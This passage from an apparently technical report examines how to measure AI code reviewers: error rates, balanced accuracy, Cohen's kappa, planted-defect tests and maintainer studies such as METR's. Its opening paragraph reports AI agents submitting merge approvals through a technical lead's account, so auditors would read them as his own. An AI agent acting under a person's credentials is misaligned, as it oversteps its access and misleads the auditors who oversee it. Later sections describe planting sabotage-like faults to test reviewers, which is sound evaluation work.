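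Manji recommends running the five-step check on a schedule and reporting a separate result for each branch, along with a log of every change to the protection settings. Checking Bashi AI's 786 changes took only about a thousand requests to GitHub. During the study, the team adopted only one of the eight measures on Manji's checklist, making its merge scripts read the required test result instead of a summary. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the version customers use. Three days later, the agents were still using Manji's account, and no auditor had assessed the evidence. Manji expects an auditor to read the merges' approvals as the technical lead's own and plans to disclose that agents submitted them.

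## False acceptance and false rejection on changes with known answers

To measure a reviewer's error rates, researchers need changes that they already know to be defective or sound. They remove anything that gives the answer away, have the reviewer judge each change, and count the two kinds of error separately to get the false acceptance rate (FA) and the false rejection rate (FR).

Hiding the answer takes some care, because a reviewer with internet access might find the official fix. A reviewer that sees a faulty and a correct version together can also pick the better one without being able to judge either alone, and in a real gate it would have no correct version to compare with. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI reviewers on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Each model saw one version of a design at a time, without file names or comments that hinted at the answer.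 When shown both versions side by side, most models picked the correct one more reliably than they had judged the two separately.

The number of changes limits the precision of both rates. If a reviewer refuses 2 of 35 sound changes, its measured false rejection rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%.

### Balanced accuracy and the defect share of accepted changes

Balanced accuracy combines the two error rates into one number. It is the average of the share of defective changes the reviewer refuses and the share of sound changes it accepts:

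Balanced accuracy = [(1 − FA) + (1 − FR)] / 2

The reviewer in the running example, with an FA of 45% and an FR of 5%, scores 75%. A gate that accepts everything or decides at random scores 50%. If a tenth of the changes were defective, the gate that accepts everything would score 90% on ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that looked for the 83 policy violations among 1,000 items. The first missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless items. The second missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The second has the higher ordinary accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), because balanced accuracy gives the 83 violations as much total weight as the 917 harmless items.

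The same paper shows how an imperfect judge makes real differences look smaller. Applied to a gate, this means that when the share of defective changes rises, the blocking rate rises by only (1 − FA − FR) times as much. With the error rates above, that factor is 0.5, so if one author agent's changes are defective 10 percentage points more often than another's, the gate will block them only 5 points more often.

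Balanced accuracy does not show how much defective code gets through, because that also depends on the defect share of the submitted changes, p. The defect share of the accepted changes is:

p·FA / [p·FA + (1 − p)(1 − FR)]

The next table applies this formula to two gates with error rates close to those in the two main experiments below. It also shows how many of the refused changes are sound.

| Defect share submitted | FA 45%, FR 5%: defective among accepted | FA 45%, FR 5%: sound among refused | FA 1%, FR 4%: defective among accepted | FA 1%, FR 4%: sound among refused |
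|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 82% | 0.02% | 66% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 45% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 30% | 16.9% | 18% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 50% | 32.1% | 8% | 1.0% | 4% |

The first gate roughly halves the share of defective changes when that share is small, and the second nearly eliminates them. But when only 2% of submitted changes are defective, most refusals at both gates are wrong. So a team with a very good author agent should expect most of its reviewer's objections to be mistaken, even if the reviewer is also good.

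### Claude reviewers on 90 Django changes

Shen and colleagues tested reviewers on changes that already looked finished. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether coding agents have resolved real GitHub issues. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had written stronger tests for the benchmark. They targeted code the old tests never reached and generated plausible but incorrect solutions to find what the old tests missed. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the top agents' solutions that had passed before.

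The experiment used changes to Django, a Python web framework. A change counted as defective if it passed the old tests but failed the stronger ones, and as sound if it passed both. After some label corrections, the sample contained 55 defective and 35 sound changes.

Each reviewer was a Claude model running in Claude Code without internet access. It received the text of the issue and a copy of Django with the change applied, and it could write and run its own tests. It was instructed to refuse a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Three models reviewed every change once at each of three effort levels, for a total of 810 reviews.

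| Model and effort | Defective changes accepted (of 55) | Sound changes refused (of 35) | Balanced accuracy | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 63.5% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 73.5% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 74.4% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 64.4% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 65.7% | $0.027 |
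| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 71.2% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 58.1% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 58.2% | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 68.8% | $0.008 |

Every model caught more defective changes at higher effort, but even the best setting accepted 45% of them. For Opus, nearly all of the gain came between low and medium effort, where each additional defective change caught cost $0.41. Going from medium to high caught one more, for $2.30. Sonnet caught six more at high effort than at medium, and Haiku caught seven more. Haiku at high effort caught 27, almost as many as the 29 Opus caught at medium, for about 8% of the price.

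Haiku's results also show that balanced accuracy can hide a difference in errors, since it is almost identical at low and medium effort. If 167 of 1,000 submitted changes were defective, medium effort would stop about 24 more defective changes than low effort, but it would also reject about 119 more sound ones. Medium effort is then better only if a missed defect is at least five times as harmful as a false rejection.

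The researchers preregistered only the Opus part of the experiment. They filed their hypotheses and analysis publicly before the main reviews began, so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the data. They correctly predicted that high effort would accept fewer defective changes than low effort. High effort caught 13 that low effort had accepted and missed one that low effort caught. They also correctly predicted that medium effort would accept at most 15 percentage points more defective changes than high. The difference was 1.8 points, and its margin of error stayed within the 15-point limit. They expected medium to cost at least 30% less than high, but it cost only 20% less.

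The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory because the researchers never filed the plan for them and replaced its hypotheses after collecting the data. These models also returned 15 verdicts that the software could not read. The researchers counted those as refusals, so an unreadable verdict on a defective change counted as catching the defect.

The low false rejection rates at low effort are weaker evidence of good judgment than they appear, because a reviewer that accepts by default never rejects a sound change. In some reviews the model skipped its "thinking", the working it writes out before it answers, and all of those reviews ended in acceptance. They account for 12 of the 33 sound changes that Opus accepted at low effort.

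### Disputed labels in the Django sample

Based only on the two sets of tests, 60 changes were originally labeled defective and 30 sound. After the reviews, Shen and colleagues checked all 90 labels against seven written rules and corrected 11. They relabeled eight changes from defective to sound. In seven of these, the failing test had checked a detail of the official fix that was not in the issue, such as the wording of a message, and in the eighth the test was broken. They relabeled the other three from sound to defective because they found an input that the official fix handles and the change does not.

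Correcting the labels lowered Opus's false acceptance rate at high effort from 55% to 45% and its false rejection rate from 17% to 6%. Researchers who correct labels after they know the verdicts can easily favour the reviewer, especially if they recheck only the cases where it disagreed with the label. Shen's team reduced that risk by checking every label and setting the rules before rescoring. The outcome of each preregistered prediction was the same under both sets of labels.

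A larger doubt is whether all 55 changes counted as defective really are. If a failing test requires more than the issue did, a reviewer that accepts the change may be right. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Its answer was yes for 6 of the changes, no for 32 and "unclear" for 14. The other three had no failing test.

Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32 changes and refused 15. The next table shows how its error rates depend on how the 32 are treated.

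| Treatment of the 32 changes | Low effort: FA | Low effort: FR | High effort: FA | High effort: FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, as in the study | 67% | 6% | 45% | 6% |
| Left out | 57% | 6% | 35% | 6% |
| Sound | 57% | 15% | 35% | 25% |

In the last row, extra effort still results in more defects caught, but also in more sound changes rejected. The true figures probably lie between the rows, since a single model did the sorting and the experiment also tested that model. Without the 32 changes, the sample is also too small to confirm that high effort works better than low effort for any of the three models.

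The reviewers' comments fit the view that many of these cases were matters of judgement. Across all settings, reviewers accepted defective changes 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, they described the defect that the stronger test checks for but decided that it didn't justify a refusal. They refused defective changes 205 times and named that defect in 146 of those reviews, so most of these refusals were not luck. Language models also did this sorting, and no person checked it.

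Opus may also have memorized some of the official fixes. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fix that did not appear in that text. This did not seem to help it catch defects. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the defective changes whose official fix it could fully reproduce, and 31% of those whose fix it could only partly reproduce. It may have accepted more of the first group because they resembled the memorized fix, or because those issues were harder. A company's private code has no published fixes for a model to memorize.

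### Reviewers that refuse correct programs

Other experiments have found almost the opposite pattern of errors. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs from three public benchmarks, with a correct and a buggy version of each. Under one prompt, the models only had to judge whether the program met its written requirement. A second prompt also required an explanation, and a third required an explanation and a fix.

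The models rejected a lot of correct code, and usually rejected more when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. On the HumanEval benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it also had to give an explanation and a fix, while its false acceptance rate fell from 2.4% to zero. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, false rejection rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, and false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

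In nearly half of the explanations for false rejections, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen concluded that asking models for explanations and fixes pushes them towards finding fault.

Whether a reviewer model gives its verdict or its reason first may affect its accuracy. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the model could use its explanation only to justify a decision it had already made. Mahmud tried both orders with Verilog reviewers. When three of the weaker models gave their reason before their verdict, accuracy rose by 8 points on average. Adding an instruction to trace the logic step by step helped further, but only when the reason came first. Most of the improvement came from fewer false rejections. In 15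 reviews with the verdict first, the model gave one verdict and then argued for the other in its explanation.

### Assertions that never ran

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models and first checked whether the "correct" and "buggy" labels were right. One of the three benchmarks, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), had a serious fault in the version that Jin and Chen released. Its tests looked something like this invented example for a function that squares a number:

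```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(2) == 4
    assert candidate(3) == 9
    assert candidate(5) == 25
```

Each `assert` line stops the program with an error if the comparison is false. But this code only defines a function, `check`, and the assertions run only if another line calls it, for example `check(square)`. The released tests had no such line, so any program that Python could load passed, including 252 buggy ones. Once Farrag called `check`, no buggy program passed, and 26 of the 533 "correct" entries failed.

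The missing call did not directly change the error rates, because Jin and Chen scored verdicts against the labels rather than the tests. But without the call, their tests could not expose a wrong label. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Its example gives 4 as the answer for 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. If a reviewer had rightly rejected the program labeled correct for this task, its verdict would have counted as a false rejection.

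The 533 pairs of MBPP programs cover only 91 tasks, so each correct program appears about six times, and a mistake in one is counted repeatedly. Eight programs labelled correct were faulty, and they accounted for 46 entries. More than half of the buggy versions would not run, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. In 28 cases the program was apparently correct once the indentation was repaired, so a reviewer that followed the prompt and accepted it would have been marked as making a false acceptance.

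Farrag removed these items, added Java versions of some tasks and kept 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. The "correct" programs had passed the strongest public tests available, but some were still wrong. Farrag looked for a valid input that broke each one a reviewer had rejected under the longest prompt. This search and some further checks exposed defects in 79 programs. Many of the Java ones failed because of quirks of the language, such as its limits on the size of numbers. The table gives the false rejection rate before and after Farrag adjudicated these cases.

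| What the prompt asked for | False rejection, audited labels | False rejection, adjudicated labels | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 16.0% | 5.9% | 0.8% |

Most of the apparent false rejections therefore came from programs that were defective or had ambiguous requirements. The adjudicated rates may still be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among refused programs, and a defective program that every reviewer accepted probably still counts as correct. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect. If programs that fail only when a number reaches its size limit count as correct, the false rejection rate is 5.0% when reviewers give only a verdict and 8.7% when they also give an explanation and fix.

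Faulty labels explain only a small part of the difference from the original study. When scored exactly as in that study, Farrag's reviewers rejected 20.3% of the correct programs when asked to explain and fix, compared with 60.7% for Jin and Chen's. The newer models are probably the main reason, but the settings and system prompt also changed.

If 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy, asking reviewers for explanations and fixes adds about two false rejections but also produces about nine fixes that pass the tests. However, reviewers also "fixed" programs labelled correct, and 17.5% of those fixes failed the tests or would not run. An author agent that applies every suggested fix could therefore break a correct change.

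Running a reviewer's proposed fix can expose some mistaken refusals. Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs the original program and the fix on the same inputs. If both pass the tests and always give the same output, or if only the fix fails, the filter overturns the refusal. In Farrag's replication, it overturned 62 of 195 refusals of programs labelled correct. But the filter needs working tests. It also overturned eight justified refusals of buggy programs from MBPP when that benchmark's assertions were not called, and none when they were.

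Repeated reviews were less consistent here than in the Django experiment, where Opus never changed its verdict in 20 repeats. Farrag happened to sample 167 refusals of correct programs twice, and 28 of them (17%) became acceptances the second time.

### Why false acceptance is 1% in one study and about 50% in another

One model, Claude Haiku 5.5, took part in three of these experiments.

| Changes reviewed | Haiku's false acceptance rate | Haiku's false rejection rate |
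|---|---|---|
| Farrag: short Python and Java programs, verdict only, audited labels | At most about 6% | 10.8% |
| Mahmud: Verilog designs | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Shen and colleagues: Django changes, high effort | 51% | 11% |

The 6% figure is an upper limit, calculated as if Haiku made all of the false acceptances among the six reviewers. The prompts and tools also differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a gap, since Haiku had the most help in the Django experiment, where it could run code.

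The main reason is how the researchers chose the defective changes. Farrag used short functions with written requirements, usually with one planted bug, and kept only buggy programs that failed their tests. Shen and colleagues used changes that agents had written to fix real issues in a large codebase. They kept a defective change only if it had passed the benchmark's original tests, which excluded every change with an obvious fault.

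A reviewer's false acceptance rate can depend heavily on which defective changes reach it. Suppose an author agent produces 1,000 defective changes, 900 of them obvious and 100 subtle. The reviewer misses 1% of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, so it accepts 59 in total, a false acceptance rate of 5.9%. If automated tests stop all the obvious ones first, the same reviewer sees only the 100 subtle changes and accepts 50 of them, a false acceptance rate of 50%.

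Most gates in real pipelines work alongside tests, so a false acceptance rate measured on programs that fail their tests mainly describes defects that the tests would have stopped. The Django result is a closer measure of what the reviewer adds, even though some of its labels are doubtful. With the 32 disputed changes left out, Opus at high effort still accepted 35% of the defective changes, far more than 1%.

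Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study, which compares hospital patients who have clear infections with people from an unrelated clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of uninfected people. In a second study, of the general population, more cases are borderline and the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's.

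An error rate therefore describes how a reviewer performs on a particular set of changes. Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common defects are, as Collot and colleagues claim, if the mix of changes within the defective and sound groups stays the same. But when an author agent improves, its remaining defects may be harder to find, so the reviewer's false acceptance rate can rise as the defect share falls. A team that puts its own defect share into the formula above still needs error rates measured on changes like its own.

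False acceptance rates depend on the kind of defect as well as its subtlety. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, classifies defects by severity and reports that all the review agents it tested found high-severity defects more often than low-severity ones. The agents also tended to miss defects that depended on code or systems outside the change. A single false acceptance rate hides these differences, so a team that worries most about one kind of defect, such as payment errors, should measure the rate for that kind separately.

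### Planting defects in a live queue

A team can create changes with known answers by planting defects in its own review queue. It takes a change it believes is sound, inserts a fault, and confirms with a private test that the fault is real. It then submits the change from the usual author account with the usual kind of description, and withdraws it after the gate decides but before it can merge. The share of planted defects that the gate accepts is its false acceptance rate for defects of that kind, measured under the gate's everyday instructions, tools and workload. Anthropic's security team does something similar when it tries to slip malicious changes past new reviewers.

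If the gate accepts 10 of 100 planted defects, its true acceptance rate for such defects is probably between 5% and 18%. The team should leave planted changes out of its ordinary acceptance and blocking rates, since they raise the proportion of defective changes in the queue. The team also needs to test the gate on sound changes, because a gate that rejects everything would catch every planted defect.

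Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, tested a pipeline in which AI agents write tools to analyse X-ray data. Zhou sent 65 planted defects and 69 control changes with no planted defect through the pipeline's automated checks and its reviewer agent. The checks stopped 18 of the defects, and the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, stopped 46 of the remaining 47. But the reviewer also refused 40 of the 69 controls.

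A reviewer that refuses 58% of the controls would stop about 27 of the 47 planted defects without noticing any of them. Zhou therefore had a model check the reviewer's stated reasons, and it found that 44 of the 46 refusals of defective changes named the planted defect. Most of the reviewer's objections to the controls pointed to real weaknesses in their tests or code, so a control was not necessarily sound just because it had no planted defect. The reviewer's balanced accuracy was 70%, close to that of Haiku at high effort on the Django changes, but this reviewer refused too many changes, while Haiku accepted too many.

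Eight models reviewed the same changes. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. Zhou chose the model that caught the most defects, although it also rejected the most controls. That choice makes sense if a bad tool would corrupt later research and another round of revision takes little effort.

Planted defects can also be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs, using real mistakes by AI models and artificial faults that altered a single operation. Twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that this is because an artificial fault changes one visible symbol, while an AI model's mistake sits in code that the model wrote to look right. If the same ratio held for a team's code, a gate that accepted 2% of planted defects would accept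 about 6% of natural ones, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

Planted defects also vary in realism. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of faults inserted into machine-learning code, includes realism ratings from 1 to 5. The lowest-rated faults are open sabotage with a made-up comment to justify it, and the highest-rated closely resemble honest mistakes. A team that reports a false acceptance rate from planted defects should describe the defects, since a reviewer could do very well on open sabotage and badly on faults that look like honest mistakes.

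Faults that AI agents introduced on their own would be better test material, but *Tricky²* (2026), which also relies on inserted bugs, notes that they are hard to collect in large numbers because researchers rarely know which code an AI wrote and often can't access it. A team that runs its own agents has both the code and the records. It can resubmit old changes that passed review and later turned out to be faulty, with the surrounding code restored to its state at the time. This set contains only defects that someone eventually noticed. Because all of them got past the gate once, the set will make the reviewer look worse than it is on defects in general.

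Small sets of planted defects can give misleading results even when the defects are realistic. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) compared four review set-ups on eight cases, with three runs of each. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and set-up, the three runs either all succeeded or all failed. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, that would happen in only about eight combinations. Three runs on one case therefore give much less information than single runs on three cases, and an apparent result disappeared once the analysis accounted for the similarity between repeated runs. A team with a fixed budget for reviews learns more by planting additional defects than by repeating reviews of the same ones.

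## Human judgement as the reference

Most of the known answers in the last section came from tests, which cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. A project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, also consider whether they could work with a change for years. Their verdicts are therefore an obvious standard for a reviewer agent, although maintainers often disagree.

### What people judge beyond the tests

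More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote down their standards for FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a good change solves the problem without breaking anything else, passes the project's build and style checks, and comes with tests that fail on the old code. It also touches only what it needs to, follows the project's conventions and is easy to read. For each task, the maintainer decided which criteria were "blockers", meaning that failing them would stop a merge.

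In one task, an agent had to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer had made correct use of the helper a condition of approval, so the change is defective by that standard even though it would pass any test of the program's output.

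*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark built from 2,269 GitHub reviews that took at least two rounds. About 65% of the problems that the human reviewers pointed out concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, including names, comments, layout, structure and missing tests. Another 35% concerned what the program does, and security made up less than 1%.

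Researchers can turn some of these requirements into tests once a maintainer has stated them. *SWE-Gate* (2026) did this for 303 repair tasks in 75 repositories, using one set of tests to check whether the repair works and another to check whether it meets a requirement drawn from maintainers' reviews. A gate can then enforce the requirement as a fixed check, but a reviewer still has to notice requirements nobody has written down.

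### How often people disagree

*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) studied 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities where reviewers give each version of a change a positive or negative score. Between 15% and 37% of the versions studied received both. When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, the projects eventually merged the change 71% of the time.

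In those 71% of cases, the objector may still have been right about the version they read, because authors in Qt's main library often revised the change to deal with the objection. A merge is therefore a reference label only for the version that merged. Rejections can mislead too, because projects often abandoned the most divisive changes for reasons outside the code, such as the release schedule or a competing solution to the same problem. A merge also doesn't establish that the code works, as Qi and colleagues found when they tested merged speed improvements.

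People also disagree about individual findings. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether reported mismatches between a program and its specification were genuine. All five reached a decision on 18 findings and were unanimous on 6 of them. Pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time on average. Some of the disagreement was about what the specification should contain, which reading the code more carefully would not settle. The three experts who checked review comments for Pereira and colleagues had pairwise agreement of 48% to 75%.

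### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of changes on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high even if knowing one reviewer's verdict barely helps you predict the other's. In this invented example, a person and a reviewer agent judge the same 100 changes.

| | Agent accepts | Agent blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Person blocks | 4 | 1 | 5 |
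| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The agent and the person agreed on 92 of the 100 changes, but the agent blocked only one of the five that the person blocked. An agent that accepted every change would have agreed with the person on 95.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance if each kept their overall acceptance rate but chose changes at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

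If the two reviewers each accept 95% of changes, by chance they would both accept a change 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both block it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. They agreed on 92% of changes, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The agent that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. If the two reviewers had each accepted half the changes and still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84.

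Real reviews show the same effect in a milder form. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters examined 150 automated checks that test whether coding agents follow a repository's rules. One rater accepted 135 and the other 128, and they agreed on 141, or 94%. Because both accepted most of the checks, they would have agreed on 78% by chance, so kappa was 0.72.

Kappa depends on the share of changes that are defective as well as on the reviewers. Suppose the gate in the running example, with a false acceptance rate of 45% and a false rejection rate of 5%, is compared with perfectly accurate labels. If 10% of submitted changes are defective, raw agreement is 91% and kappa is 0.50. If only 2% are defective, raw agreement rises to 94% and kappa falls to 0.25, although the gate's error rates are the same. Kappas from different sets of changes are therefore hard to compare. Kappa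 also weights false acceptances and false rejections equally, so a team should publish the four inner cells of the table along with it.

A low kappa between an agent and a person may be due to either of them, so it helps to know how well two people agree on the same material. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) used a model to decide whether a later change had fixed an earlier one. The model's kappa with human annotators was 0.78, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.77. On that question, replacing one annotator with the model would have made little difference to agreement.

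### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would merge changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that also supplied the Django changes in the last section. Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by AI agents. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the 31 that had failed served as a side check.

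The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had originally merged. They knew that some of the changes came from people but not which ones. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

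To compare the two standards, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In the side check, maintainers wanted to accept a failing change for only 1 of the 27 issues, which supports this assumption, although METR did not pick those changes at random.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score. METR's published gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%.

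### Adjusting for the 68% baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rate for agents by 0.68, so that a score of 100% means "accepted as often as merged human work". This raises the agents' average acceptance rate from 23% to about 34% and narrows the gap between it and their average test score from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. The test scores stay the same because every human change passed the tests.

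METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after this adjustment. The averages imply a figure nearer 40%, since 34 is just under 60% of 58.

METR's adjustment treats every merged human change as sound, which gives the maintainers a false rejection rate of 32%. It assumes that they reject sound changes by agents at the same rate and never accept defective ones. If they accepted 10% of defective changes, about 51% of the agents' test-passing changes would be sound, compared with 58% under METR's method.

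Some of the 32% may reflect changed standards rather than noise, because current maintainers judged old work without its original discussion. They rated the average human change 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many refusals were over details. METR found a similar gap under a looser standard that passed any change rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, 32 of which were accepted. The true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since these were already part of their projects. If that made them more willing to accept those changes, the true baseline is lower than 68% and the adjusted gap is smaller.

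This baseline matters when testing a reviewer agent on changes that people once merged. A measured false rejection rate of 32% would look very poor, but experienced maintainers refused the same share.

### Why the maintainers refused changes

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most refusals: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are faults that the benchmark's tests missed, but code refused for low quality often works. A gate meant to stop only malfunctioning code should accept many of those low-quality changes, so a team has to decide which reasons count before it uses such verdicts as reference labels.

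The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing changes didn't solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality, so the maintainers' acceptance rate barely rose. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

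The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it's impossible to tell whether pytest's standards are higher or its maintainer was a stricter reviewer. Maintainers saw several attempts at the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient. Yu and colleagues did observe a rise in approvals, but over many more reviews.

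The main limitation is that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. Human contributors normally revise their work, and so do author agents in a pipeline like the Claude Code team's. METR states that better prompting or feedback could fix many of the problems, and that the result does not show a basic limit on what agents can do. The study also covers models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which are now well behind the best. The gap seemed to widen with newer models, but that trend is weak and loses statistical significance without GPT-5.

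Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with newer agents. FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, is the closest follow-up, but its maintainers wrote grading criteria in advance instead of judging each change. Software applies the criteria, and a language model grades code quality. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, where a change that fails any blocker scores zero. That result can't be compared with METR's, because the tasks are harder and the benchmark has no baseline for merged human changes. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and the public leaderboard now shows version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

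### How closely model judges match people

Human review is slow, so many researchers use a language model as the judge and check it against people on a sample. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) asked coding agents to build 20 programs from written descriptions, in most cases starting from a partial codebase. A model then judged whether each submission had broken an explicit rule, such as a ban on certain libraries. Several people judged the same submissions, and the researchers took the majority verdict as correct. The model agreed with that verdict 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710.

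Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 49%, which is possible only if the model and the people both found violations in about half of the cases. At most gates, the mix is much less even. If the model and the people each accepted 90% of changes and still agreed on 85.2%, kappa would be only 0.18. The task was also easier to define than general code review, because the rules were explicit.

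Zheng and colleagues checked the consistency of models and people separately when creating the reference labels for MCR-Bench. A model extracted the defects that reviewers had raised and tracked whether the code's author fixed them. The researchers ran this step three times and kept only the reviews for which all three runs matched. Two developers then independently checked each remaining review, with a kappa of 0.87, and a third helped settle disagreements.

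That is far better agreement than in most of the studies above, but it was easier to reach because the filter had removed the ambiguous cases and the developers were checking a proposed answer rather than each finding one alone. The labels also cover only defects that the original reviewers raised. If an AI reviewer finds a genuine bug they missed, the benchmark has no label for it.

The researchers then tested several ways to score AI-written reviews. Four senior developers examined a random 10% of the reviews and recorded how many of the known defects each had found. The next table shows how well each automatic method agreed with the developers. It uses weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones.

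| Scoring method | Weighted kappa with the developers |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the wording of the AI's comments and the reference | 0.21–0.27 |
| A model rates the overall quality of the comments | 0.55–0.60 |
| A model decides whether a comment identifies a particular known defect | 0.67–0.73 |

Word overlap does badly because two reviewers can describe the same bug in different words. With all three judge models, the narrow question about one defect worked better than a general rating. This fits the earlier finding by Pereira and colleagues that judges differ far more on usefulness than on detection. Even the best judge here agreed with the developers less closely than the two developers who checked the labels agreed with each other, although those two were doing a different task.

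Human ratings are sometimes too unreliable to test a model judge against. *VeeReview* used a model to judge whether the work in a change came with matching tests or other verification, and planned to compare it with people on 25 changes. The people's kappa with one another was 0.154, but the study's plan required at least 0.61. The model also failed its own agreement test, but because the people agreed so little, nobody can tell how many of the disagreements were the model's mistakes.

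The same study shows why a judge's errors should be counted separately for each group of changes. The judge wrongly withheld credit for verification in 38% of cases for human-written changes and 23% for agent-written ones, measured against labels settled after the raters disagreed. Using this judge to compare the two groups would have made the agents look better relative to humans than they were.

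In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most benchmarks that use a model as judge do not report how well its scores match expert ratings. Many studies that used human raters left out the number of raters, their experience, their instructions or how often they agreed. Khan and colleagues recommend that every benchmark test its judge on a separate set of human-rated examples and collect reviews from several experts for each change, since two good reviewers may raise different but equally valid points.

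### Auditing both sides of a live gate

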